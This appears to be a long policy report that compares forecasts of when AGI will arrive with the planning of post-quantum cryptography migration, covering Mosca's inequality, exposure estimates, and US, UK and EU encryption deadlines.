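It is unclear which row corresponds to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. General human-level ability is broader than coding. METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software work, while a year in most jobs also involves colleagues, changing instructions and results that nobody can score.

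### A forecast that went out and came back

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depicts AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman during 2027, the most likely year in their forecast. Their median dates were somewhat later because the forecast also gave some probability to much later years.

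Many readers missed the distinction, and when the group published later dates, the press reported a retreat. Sarma and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as shifting from about 2027 to about 2030. In January 2026 the group replied that it had never been confident of AGI in 2027, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. Within three months the group was moving its dates earlier again.

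| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI, as in the scenario | Most likely year 2027, medians later |
| Around January 2026 | AGI | Kokotajlo: about 2030 |
| April 2026 | A company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to code | Kokotajlo: median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner keep only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
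| November 2026 | The same | All authors: likely in 2027 |

The April row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Because the milestones differ, some movements look larger in the table than they are and others don't show, but the last two rows are directly comparable and less than three months apart.

The new evidence in between was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their August model had given a less than 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November, even with the settings of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest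 progress.

They then made new forecasts. Extending recent progress in a straight line gave dates between July and December 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also filtered their model to keep only the simulated futures in which AI was multiplying progress by 1.7 in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Filtering a model on new evidence is reasonable, but this result relies on a small and unusual fraction of the model's futures, and the group has not settled on an explanation for why the model's prediction was off. The forecasts also share much of their evidence, most of it about one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

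Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had endorsed METR's findings and then grew doubtful. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models, which hardly anyone there would accept. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of an older one, and their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3. People are poor judges of this. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. (The tools have improved a great deal since, but that is no reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.)

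Tadepalli's other main objection matters more for governments. Faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but it is little evidence that the resulting systems would then master medicine, law or management, where data are slow to collect and success is harder to measure. Lifland and colleagues put a 35 to 65 percent chance on AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That estimate depends on progress in AI research carrying over to other fields, which the METR report did not examine.

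Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. In November, the news site Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance that "minimal AGI", AI that can do the mental work people typically can, would arrive before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

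| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Does the mental work people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | Passes the site's list of tests | Median about 2033 |
| FRI's experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
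| Grace's respondents | 2023 | Can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace's respondents | 2023 | Can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI, not only because they define their targets differently. The AI Futures Project sets a harder target than FRI, requiring AI to beat the best experts and not just strong professionals, yet its date is more than 20 years earlier.

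Suppose a ministry drew up its 2027 to 2030 budget in January 2026, when Kokotajlo's forecast put AGI around the end of that period. By November, his forecast might put it in the first year. The ministry can't practically revise its plan after every update, but it can estimate the chance that AGI arrives before the plan ends. If that chance rose from 50 to 80 percent, then by the earlier rule for encryption, the loss a measure must prevent to be worth buying would fall from twice its cost to 1.25 times. Few decisions would change as a result. FRI's experts, however, imply a chance well below 20 percent by 2030, so the loss would have to be more than five times the cost. The ministry's choice of forecaster therefore matters much more than the month in which it checks the forecast, and it can allow for the disagreement between forecasters by holding some money in reserve.

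### Who has been right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what a leader promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

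Some of the forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the FRI panel, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. Most panellists expected AI to reach a three-hour horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview passed that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion in July.

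AI has advanced in mathematics faster than nearly all forecasters expected. In December 2024, AI Impacts again surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel gave a 60 percent chance of this happening by 2040. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

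Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated progress. First, progress had recently sped up, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misjudged how test scores rise. On a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to one from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

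Famous predictions have a different record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five whose deadlines had passed by September. Four were wrong, including forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the most publicized claims, which tend to be the boldest, so five cases show little about forecasters in general. The results do fit Todd's finding that company leaders tend to give early dates.

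*AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 did fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. A writer at the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that one measure was far below this average. By the group's own estimate, AI's boost to productivity was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. But in November the group judged AI's acceleration of research to be five months ahead of the scenario. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but such a reversal within a year shows how poorly anyone can yet measure the quantity on which the 2027 forecasts depend.

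Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, but they underestimated how well it would perform on tests. This is a reason not to move every forecast earlier by the same amount.

### How far the record can be trusted

Todd scored forecasts of events that were mostly a year or two away. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and older attempts are discouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. The same line of research found that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are asked. The estimates from the 2023 survey and FRI's 2026 panel, both 24 years, fit this pattern, but those from the 2016 and 2019 surveys, at about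 40 years, do not.

Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. Superforecasters are identified by their accuracy on questions that resolve within months, which gives them regular feedback. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate, and there is no evidence yet on which group more accurately predicts events decades away.

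Tests of AI ability become less useful as models approach the top score. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, close to the human experts' 90. Later models scored so close together near the top that the exam could no longer rank them. Some of the gain may have come from memorizing questions seen in training, since GPT-4 could guess a deleted answer option 57 percent of the time. Models are now near the top of FrontierMath too, with only six points left to gain.

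FrontierMath also illustrates the forecasters' ties to the companies they are forecasting. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a high score. Company leaders also have a reason to impress investors. The laboratories hold the most informative data, on how much AI speeds up AI research, and outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to release. Outside modellers have weaknesses too. One small team typically builds each influential model, and Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the results. The AI Futures Project also campaigns for a pause in AI development, so its forecasts are partly an attempt to change what happens.

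For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues consider specific dates weak evidence. They give more weight to the growth of computing power and investment, and to how forecasts from surveys, platforms and models all moved earlier over five years. That seems right, though these methods are less independent than they appear, because everyone is reacting to the same new AI models.

Some researchers reject the question of when human-level AI will arrive. They argue that AI is uneven and can write expert code while failing at simple physical reasoning. If it stays uneven, there is no single scale for measuring progress and no moment when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues reply that performing every task at the level of a human expert is a clear definition even if progress towards it is uneven. But AGI's arrival remains hard to forecast because, as they acknowledge, a system that beats people in 80 percent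 of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. They suggest tracking several abilities separately, which also suits governments better, since a health ministry and a cyber agency worry about different ones.

### The evidence compared with the quantum case

The two-curve calculation for quantum computers compares the supply of qubits with the number required. AI's supply curve, which tracks what working systems can do, is better measured, because every major model release adds a data point and forecasters find out within months if they were wrong. By contrast, nobody has yet run a fault-tolerant quantum computer large enough to attack a real cryptographic key.

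Human-level AI has no known requirement comparable to the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048. Physicists disagree about whether that number is a million or a hundred thousand, but they agree on the task and can inspect one another's designs. In the earlier example, the tenfold difference shifted the date by about five years. In the table of task lengths, moving the end point from a working week to a working year shifts the date by only two or three years. This smaller shift makes the AI estimate look more precise, but it depends on the assumption that a system able to do a year's software work could also do everyone else's job, and no calculation supports that.

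AGI's arrival would also be harder to confirm than the factoring of RSA-2048, which anyone could check by multiplying two primes on a laptop. FRI had to define AGI's arrival as the point at which more than half of its panel agrees that it has happened.

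## Lead time: when preparation must begin

An agency can work out when to start replacing its encryption even though forecasts of a CRQC differ by decades. The rule it needs is Mosca's inequality, which Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, put forward ten years before the latest of his surveys. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years migration takes, and $z$ the number of years until a CRQC exists. Data is exposed if

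$$x + y > z$$

The two periods add up because the agency keeps using the old encryption until migration ends, and the last message it sends that way must stay secret for another $x$ years. For example, a ministry's files might need 10 years of secrecy and its migration might take 7. If it begins at the end of 2026, it finishes at the end of 2033, and its last vulnerable message is sensitive until the end of 2043. All its traffic from now on is safe only if no CRQC exists before then.

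Missing the limit by a little exposes fewer sensitive messages than missing it by a lot. If a CRQC appeared at the end of 2042, an adversary could read only the messages from 2033 that were still sensitive, but if it appeared at the end of 2038, the adversary could read five years of sensitive messages.

### Signatures

An attacker needs a working CRQC to forge a signature, so most signatures, such as those on a login or a payment, only need to be secure when someone checks them. For these, $x$ is zero and the condition becomes $y > z$. The same ministry's signatures are safe if no CRQC exists before the end of 2033, ten years earlier than the limit for its files.

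Some signatures have to last much longer. Many devices install new firmware (their built-in software) only if its signature matches a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. A satellite launched at the end of 2033 with a quantum-vulnerable key and a 15-year working life would accept updates forged with any CRQC built before the end of 2048. For such cases, *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a migration framework for large networks, adds the required lifetime of the key or signed item to the migration time, so the sum again includes an $x$. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* also lists root certificates, which are used to authenticate other keys, and code-signing certificates. A forger who breaks one of these keeps access until somebody notices the breach or revokes the certificate.

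Gershteyn and Alber applied the rule to Bitcoin and Ethereum, which rely on digital signatures. A migration begun in 2026 would finish between 2029 and 2031, before even a quantum computer that arrived in 2035. In their model, the migration finished too late only if it was delayed until about 2033 and the quantum computer arrived early.

### Using probabilities for the date

Nobody knows $z$, but a planner can replace it with $F(t)$, the chance that a CRQC exists within $t$ years. The chance that some data is exposed is then $F(x+y)$, or $F(s+x+y)$ if the agency waits $s$ years before starting.

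Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, fitted a curve to the lower figures in Mosca and Piani's 2025 survey, 28 percent within ten years and 51 percent within 15:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/17.9)^{1.912}}$$

The curve is only an illustration. It runs through two points, and everything beyond 15 years is extrapolation. The table counts from the end of 2026 and assumes a seven-year migration.

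| What needs protection | Chance of exposure, starting end of 2026 | Chance of exposure, starting end of 2030 | Extra traffic exposed by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checked at once | 15% | 33% | Not applicable |
| Data secret for 5 years | 37% | 55% | 1.9 years' worth |
| Data secret for 10 years | 60% | 74% | 2.7 years' worth |
| Data secret for 30 years | 98% | 99% | 4.0 years' worth |

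The last column is an average over all possible arrival dates, assuming that an adversary copies everything and that the ministry switches all its systems on the final day.

Waiting four extra years does the most damage for 30-year secrets, because an adversary will almost certainly be able to read every message from those years while it is still sensitive. The chance of exposure understates this damage. It rises by only one percentage point, because some exposure is nearly certain even without the delay.

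The result for ten-year data depends heavily on which forecast is used. The limit for this data is 2043, and the higher figures from the same survey put the chance of a CRQC by then at 76 percent. Gershteyn and Alber's forecast implies roughly 40 percent. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, uses arrival dates that imply about 18 percent.

### When a ten-year disagreement matters

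Suppose one adviser expects a CRQC at the end of 2035 and another at the end of 2045. Subtracting $x + y$ from each date gives the latest safe start date under that forecast.

| What needs protection | Latest start for a 2035 machine | Latest start for a 2045 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checked at once | 2028 | 2038 |
| Data secret for 10 years | 2018 | 2028 |
| Data secret for 30 years | 1998 | 2008 |

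For 30-year secrets, both advisers' start dates have passed, so the ministry should start at once. For ten-year data, they disagree about whether the ministry is eight years late or has two years left, but this hardly changes what it should do this year. The disagreement matters most for ordinary signatures, where the ministry may have to begin within two years or may be able to wait twelve, depending on which adviser is right.

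Campbell (2025) likewise argues in *Enterprise Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that an adversary can decrypt long-lived data whether a quantum computer arrives in 2028 or 2038. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* scores each service under three assumptions, that the computer is 5, 10 or 15 years away. A service that must protect data for several decades can get the top score under all three.

### How long migration takes

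Estimates of how long past cryptographic replacements took range from five years to more than twenty, partly because authors choose different end points. The cipher AES became a US standard in 2001, as the successor to DES and its stopgap, Triple DES. Campbell counts about five years for that transition, ending in 2006. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) counts 16. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, count 23, because NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024.

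Replacing SHA-1, a function used in digital signatures, took longer than planned. Researchers found a weakness in it in 2005, and NIST told federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Russ Housley, a security consultant quoted by SC Media, says the change was supposed to take five years but took about 12, even though it was "a fairly simple transition". Some older systems still use SHA-1, and NIST now recommends removing it completely by the end of 2030.

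For Mosca's inequality, migration ends when the agency's own sensitive traffic stops depending on the old method. That may happen long before the last obsolete device disappears, but it may also take longer than the agency would like because both ends of a connection have to support the new method.

Current estimates for PQC are mostly long:

- Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, say that going from a new standard to full integration has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Counted from August 2024, that means 2034 to 2044.
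- Campbell estimates 5 to 7 years for small enterprises, 8 to 12 for medium ones and 12 to 15 or more for large ones.
- *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* (2025) gives 5 to 10 years for a large enterprise.

If the ministry resembles one of Campbell's large enterprises, the limit for its ten-year files moves from 2043 to between 2048 and 2051. These estimates are expert judgements, and Campbell's come from one independent researcher.

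Hardware accounts for much of the lead time. A common post-quantum signature is 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature, and is too large for some small devices. Many organisations keep their keys in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, some of which can't run the new methods. Campbell estimates that buying, certifying and installing replacements can take two to three years. Smart meters and industrial sensors stay in service for 10 to 20 years, and many cannot receive updates remotely.

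Software can change much faster. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, began preparing in 2019 and turned on post-quantum encryption for all of them in 2022. By April 2026, this encryption covered more than 65 percent of the human traffic to the company's network. But Cloudflare does not expect to finish upgrading authentication, which depends on signatures, until 2029. An agency therefore needs at least two values of $y$, one for key agreement and one for signatures. The US executive order also gives agencies a year longer for signatures than for key agreement.

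*Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* argues from past cases that the PQC transition cannot take less than ten years, but those cases don't establish a minimum. Replacing Triple DES took 23 years partly because of technical difficulty and partly because it remained usable for many purposes, so its users had little reason to hurry. But earlier transitions replaced one algorithm at a time, while this one replaces every public-key method in use. A ministry could possibly finish in seven years, but it seems incautious to plan on that.

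### What Mosca's inequality leaves out

Most encrypted traffic is probably not worth harvesting. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) describes the typical attacker as a state that taps fibre-optic cables, which leaves no trace. Storage is cheap, according to research that Shaw cites, so the main obstacle is getting access to the line. Decryption would also be slow at first. At about 20 minutes per elliptic-curve key, one machine could break some 26,000 keys a year, a tiny part of a state's archive of intercepted traffic. Its owner would have to choose targets, and would probably choose a foreign ministry over a town council.

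The cut-off at $x$ years is also artificial, because most secrets lose value gradually. *A Formal Basis for Quantum Cryptographic Exposure Measurement under HNDL Threat* (2026) includes a rate at which copied data loses its usefulness, and models the probability that a CRQC arrives first. This is more realistic, but an agency that struggles to say how long a file must stay secret will find it no easier to estimate how fast its contents lose value.

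Even with a cut-off, $x$ varies too much for one government-wide figure. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* (2026) takes its values from existing rules. US national-security information falls into declassification tiers of 25, 50 and 75 years, health data should stay private for the patient's life, and payment-card data needs protection for only about 5 to 10 years. A cloud-based payment system might also migrate in two years or less. A common deadline fits these cases badly. *GAUGE* calculates that a 2035 deadline leaves about an 18 percent chance of exposure for data that must stay secret for five years and about 83 percent for data that must stay secret for 30.

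The inequality also doesn't show what the fixes will cost or which systems to fix first. An agency may find that 150 of its 200 systems fail the test, too many to fix in the first year. R Street Institute's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in the United States* suggests ranking them by how sensitive their data is, how important they are and how hard they are to change.

Shaw puts a price on each further year of delay. The calculation multiplies the value of the new data a system handles each year by the share an adversary can record, and by the chance that a CRQC arrives while the data is still sensitive. If a system handles \$1 million of new ten-year data a year and an adversary can record half of it, the curve above gives 0.5 × 0.28 × \$1 million, or \$140,000 a year. (Shaw's full formula also allows for ordinary thieves, who may steal the data first.)

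Shaw tried the method on four public software systems. In a national identity platform, it moved the registration files sent by enrolment centres from sixth place to first, because they must stay secret for 50 years. In a banking platform, it left the order unchanged. The arrival date explained only 3 to 17 percent of the uncertainty in the quantum cost, while the value of the data and how quickly new data replaced it explained 73 to 91 percent. Shaw's inputs were assumptions based on public documents. Both arrival curves also come from one survey and have medians less than five years apart, so a wider range of dates might explain more of the uncertainty. Still, an agency that wants a better plan will probably learn more from an inventory of its own data than from another forecast.

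### Lead times for AI

No single condition like $x + y > z$ covers the whole problem for AI. The closest counterpart is the shorter condition for signatures, $y > z$, applied to each preparation separately. A preparation will be finished too late if the time it takes ($y$) is longer than the time until the harm it addresses ($z$).

| Preparation | Must work before | Evidence on lead time |
|---|---|---|
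| Recruiting evaluators who can test AI models | A developer builds a model with dangerous abilities | About a year in the UK |
| Passing a law | Developers have to follow its rules | Over three years for the EU's AI Act, plus a phase-in |
| Adapting social insurance | Large numbers of people lose their jobs | Years, with no exact figure |
| Securing model weights | A developer trains a model worth stealing | No measured figure |

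The British government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, and the institute that grew out of it published its first test results in May 2024. That was quick, but the institute had money, political backing and specialists willing to join. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Two cases are a weak basis for planning, but they suggest that a government can build a testing team well before it can legislate.

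Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can wait for observable effects on jobs before they activate support for workers, but must start building the means to deliver it earlier. Funding for higher unemployment benefits, retraining places and benefits that move with a worker between jobs all need years of legislative and administrative work.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some protections, such as tighter access rules, can start quickly. Those that need new hardware or buildings depend on procurement and construction, which Sarma and colleagues describe as slow for computing infrastructure generally. As with harvested data, improving security after a theft doesn't recover the stolen copy. But a stolen model can do harm immediately, and it loses some of its value as better models appear.

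These lead times can also add up. Evaluators are of limited use unless they can test a model before its release, and if developers refuse access, the government may first need to pass a law. A team that takes one year to build could then wait three or four years for permission to test models. The team must also keep replacing its tests, because models outgrow them, often within two years according to Sarma and colleagues. A ministry that has moved a system to PQC may have to change it again, but not that often.

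Forecast arrival dates vary as much as the lead times. Suppose a five-year reform of unemployment insurance begins at the end of 2026 and is ready at the end of 2031. That would be comfortably early if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, because their forecasts imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could outperform top experts before the reform is a quarter finished. Employers might still take several years to replace workers, which would give the reform more time.

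Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, with some laboratory leaders expecting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. They advise governments to begin immediately and to favour actions they can carry out quickly. A government that expects AGI around 2040 should follow the usual order and begin with the measures that take longest, such as social insurance. If it expects AGI in 2028, it should instead start with measures its staff can finish within a year, because a five-year reform would arrive too late for the first shock even if it began at the start of 2027.

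## Fixed deadlines: how governments set dates for replacing encryption

Mosca's inequality gives every system its own latest safe start date, but neither a government nor its suppliers can manage thousands of systems on thousands of dates. A company that makes routers must decide years ahead whether to redesign them for PQC. It can plan around a rule that federal agencies must use PQC by the end of 2030, but it can't work out demand for the new model from a survey of experts.

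A deadline gives organisations a fixed date for finishing the work, even though no one knows when the threat will arrive. Budget officers can spread the cost over the remaining years, and auditors can check progress. A shared deadline also gets organisations to upgrade together, which matters because the first to upgrade gains little until its partners follow.

### The American dates since 2022

In May 2022, the US government set its first target in National Security Memorandum 10, "mitigating as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035" (quoted in PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap*). The target was soft because an agency that had done little could argue that little had been feasible.

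The same year, the National Security Agency (NSA) set its own schedule for national security systems, which include military and intelligence networks. Its list of approved methods, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), has deadlines between 2030 and 2033, according to Goldberg and Voci in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*. Both work at Cloudflare, which sells post-quantum services.

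In November 2024, three months after publishing its post-quantum cryptography (PQC) standards, NIST released a draft timetable for phasing out RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The draft would deprecate the weaker versions after 2030, which means agencies could still use them at their own risk, and disallow all versions after 2035.

"Weaker" here referred to attacks by ordinary computers. RSA-2048 has 112 bits of strength on that scale, and slides by Regenscheid (2026) give 128 bits for a common 256-bit elliptic curve. The draft would therefore have deprecated RSA-2048 after 2030 but allowed the curve without deprecation until 2035, although a quantum computer may break a curve of that size before it breaks RSA-2048. After Moody (2024) announced the draft on a mailing list in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, one reader wondered why NIST did not deprecate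 all the methods in 2030 or 2033. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the final version, published in October 2026, deprecates both methods at every approved key size after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that the final cut-off is unchanged.

| Date | Issued by | Systems covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | The president | Federal systems | Remove as much risk as feasible by 2035 |
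| 2022 | NSA | National security systems | Deadlines from 2030 to 2033 |
| November 2024 | NIST (draft) | Users of NIST standards | Weaker old methods deprecated after 2030, all disallowed after 2035 |
| 22 June 2026 | The president | Most sensitive civilian systems | PQC for key establishment by end of 2030, for signatures by end of 2031 |
| 24 June 2026 | Office of Management and Budget | Remaining civilian systems | PQC by 2035 |
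| October 2026 | NIST (final) | Users of NIST standards | All old methods deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

### What the June 2026 order requires

The White House order sets dates for two classes of federal system. "High value assets" are systems the government has designated as its most important, such as databases holding millions of employees' records. "High impact systems" are those where a breach could cause severe harm, including loss of life. Agencies must move both to PQC by 31 December 2030 for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a shared secret key, and by 31 December 2031 for digital signatures. The dates do not apply to national security systems.

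The order does not bind contractors yet. It gives procurement officials 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to meet NIST's standards, including those for PQC, by the end of 2030. The public can then comment before the rule becomes final. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, get help with their plans but have no deadline.

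Some accounts make the order sound broader. *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a post by the security firm GuidePoint Security, applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to contractors as well as agencies. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Orders on Quantum Computing*, writes that US government systems must make the transition. That is the order's general policy, but the dates cover only the two classes. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes an "accelerated, nationwide migration". Sources also differ on the order's number, which is 14412 in the Federal Register (2026) and 14409 in Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*.

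The order does not mention 2035, and GuidePoint describes it as trading a soft, distant target for hard, near-term ones. In fact both remain. Two days after the order, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent agencies their instructions. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, divides the work into five phases:

- 2026 to 2027: inventories and planning
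- 2027 to 2028: pilots and the first migrations
- 2028 to 2030: key establishment on priority systems
- 2031: signatures on priority systems
- by 2035: all remaining systems, depending on risk and on what suppliers offer

Vought repeats the 2022 goal of removing as much quantum risk as feasible but changes the year to 2030. He also widens the priority group to other systems with highly sensitive data, and tells agencies to include systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. Because 2030 is only four years away, a literal reading of that instruction would cover a large share of government records.

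Neither document defines what it means to "transition" a system. Goldberg and Voci point out that a system can support PQC and still accept connections that use older encryption. An attacker who can interfere with the traffic could then force a connection back to the older encryption, which is called a downgrade attack. For example, in 2014 researchers showed that SSLv3, an old web-encryption protocol, was unsafe, but many servers kept it switched on for compatibility, and attackers could force connections back to it. Vought tells agencies to make sure that devices can be set to accept only approved methods, but gives no date for switching the others off. Under NIST's timetable, that could be as late as 2035.

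### What the dates are based on

US officials have not published a forecast that explains why they chose 2030 or 2031. Vought's stated reason is that steady advances "may yield a CRQC in the coming decade", which would fit almost any date in the 2030s. Goldberg and Voci think the order's 2031 deadline for replacing signatures shows that the government sees a non-negligible chance of a CRQC around then, because forging signatures would take a working one. That is plausible, but officials may simply have allowed an extra year because signatures are harder to replace.

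The table uses the curve that Shaw fitted to Mosca and Piani's survey to estimate roughly how much the earlier dates reduce the risk. It shows the chance that a CRQC arrives in time to do harm, assuming agencies finish exactly on the deadline.

| What needs protection | Finished at end of 2035 | Finished by the new deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checked at once | 24% | 8% (end of 2031) |
| Data secret for 10 years | 67% | 46% (end of 2030) |

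The risk to signatures falls by two thirds, but the risk to data that must stay secret for ten years falls by less than a third, because adversaries can keep copying messages until the end of 2030. An agency with such data should treat 2030 as a limit and protect its most exposed traffic first. Goldberg and Voci recommend starting with traffic that crosses the public internet, where it is easiest to intercept.

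Companies have been more open about their reasons. Google moved its target to 2029 because of two new papers that, according to the digital-rights group EFF, were a big advance in the technology. Cloudflare followed in April 2026, citing research from Google and from Oratomic, a quantum-computing company. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft has the same target and has warned that a CRQC could appear within five years. These companies set earlier dates partly because they write much of their own software, sell secure services, and face no legal penalty for missing their own targets.

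### Other governments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a schedule in March 2025 under which organisations should finish their inventories and plans by 2028, their highest-priority migrations by 2031 and everything else by 2035. In June 2025, EU member states agreed on a roadmap under which they should all start migrating by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and convert as many other systems as feasible by the end of 2035. The dates for Australia and Canada in the table come from GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list kept by the mobile operators' trade association.

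| Government or company | Most sensitive systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
| Canada | 2031 | 2035 |
| Australia | 2030 | 2030 |
| Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft | 2029 | 2029 |

Similar deadlines can cover different tasks. Coker lists the UK among governments with milestones between 2028 and 2030 for making critical systems safe, but the UK's 2028 milestone covers only the inventory and the plan.

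The similar dates are weak evidence of when a CRQC will arrive. These governments read the same surveys, mostly rely on the same NIST standards and buy from many of the same suppliers, so they have good reason to copy one another. Australia's earlier date for ordinary systems probably reflects a different view of how much risk to accept and how fast agencies can work. China is working separately, with its own algorithms. It invited submissions until June 2026, and GSMA's list gave no completion date for it.

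All of these dates can change, and so far they have mostly moved earlier. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) covers 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep bringing milestones forward. A US president can replace an executive order, and Vought promises further guidance as standards and risks change. A contractor rule would be slower to change, because officials would have to propose the change and take comments again. That makes it more useful to suppliers, because a company that has redesigned its products for 2030 would lose money if the government moved the date to 2033, and might not believe the next deadline.

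### Whether agencies do the work

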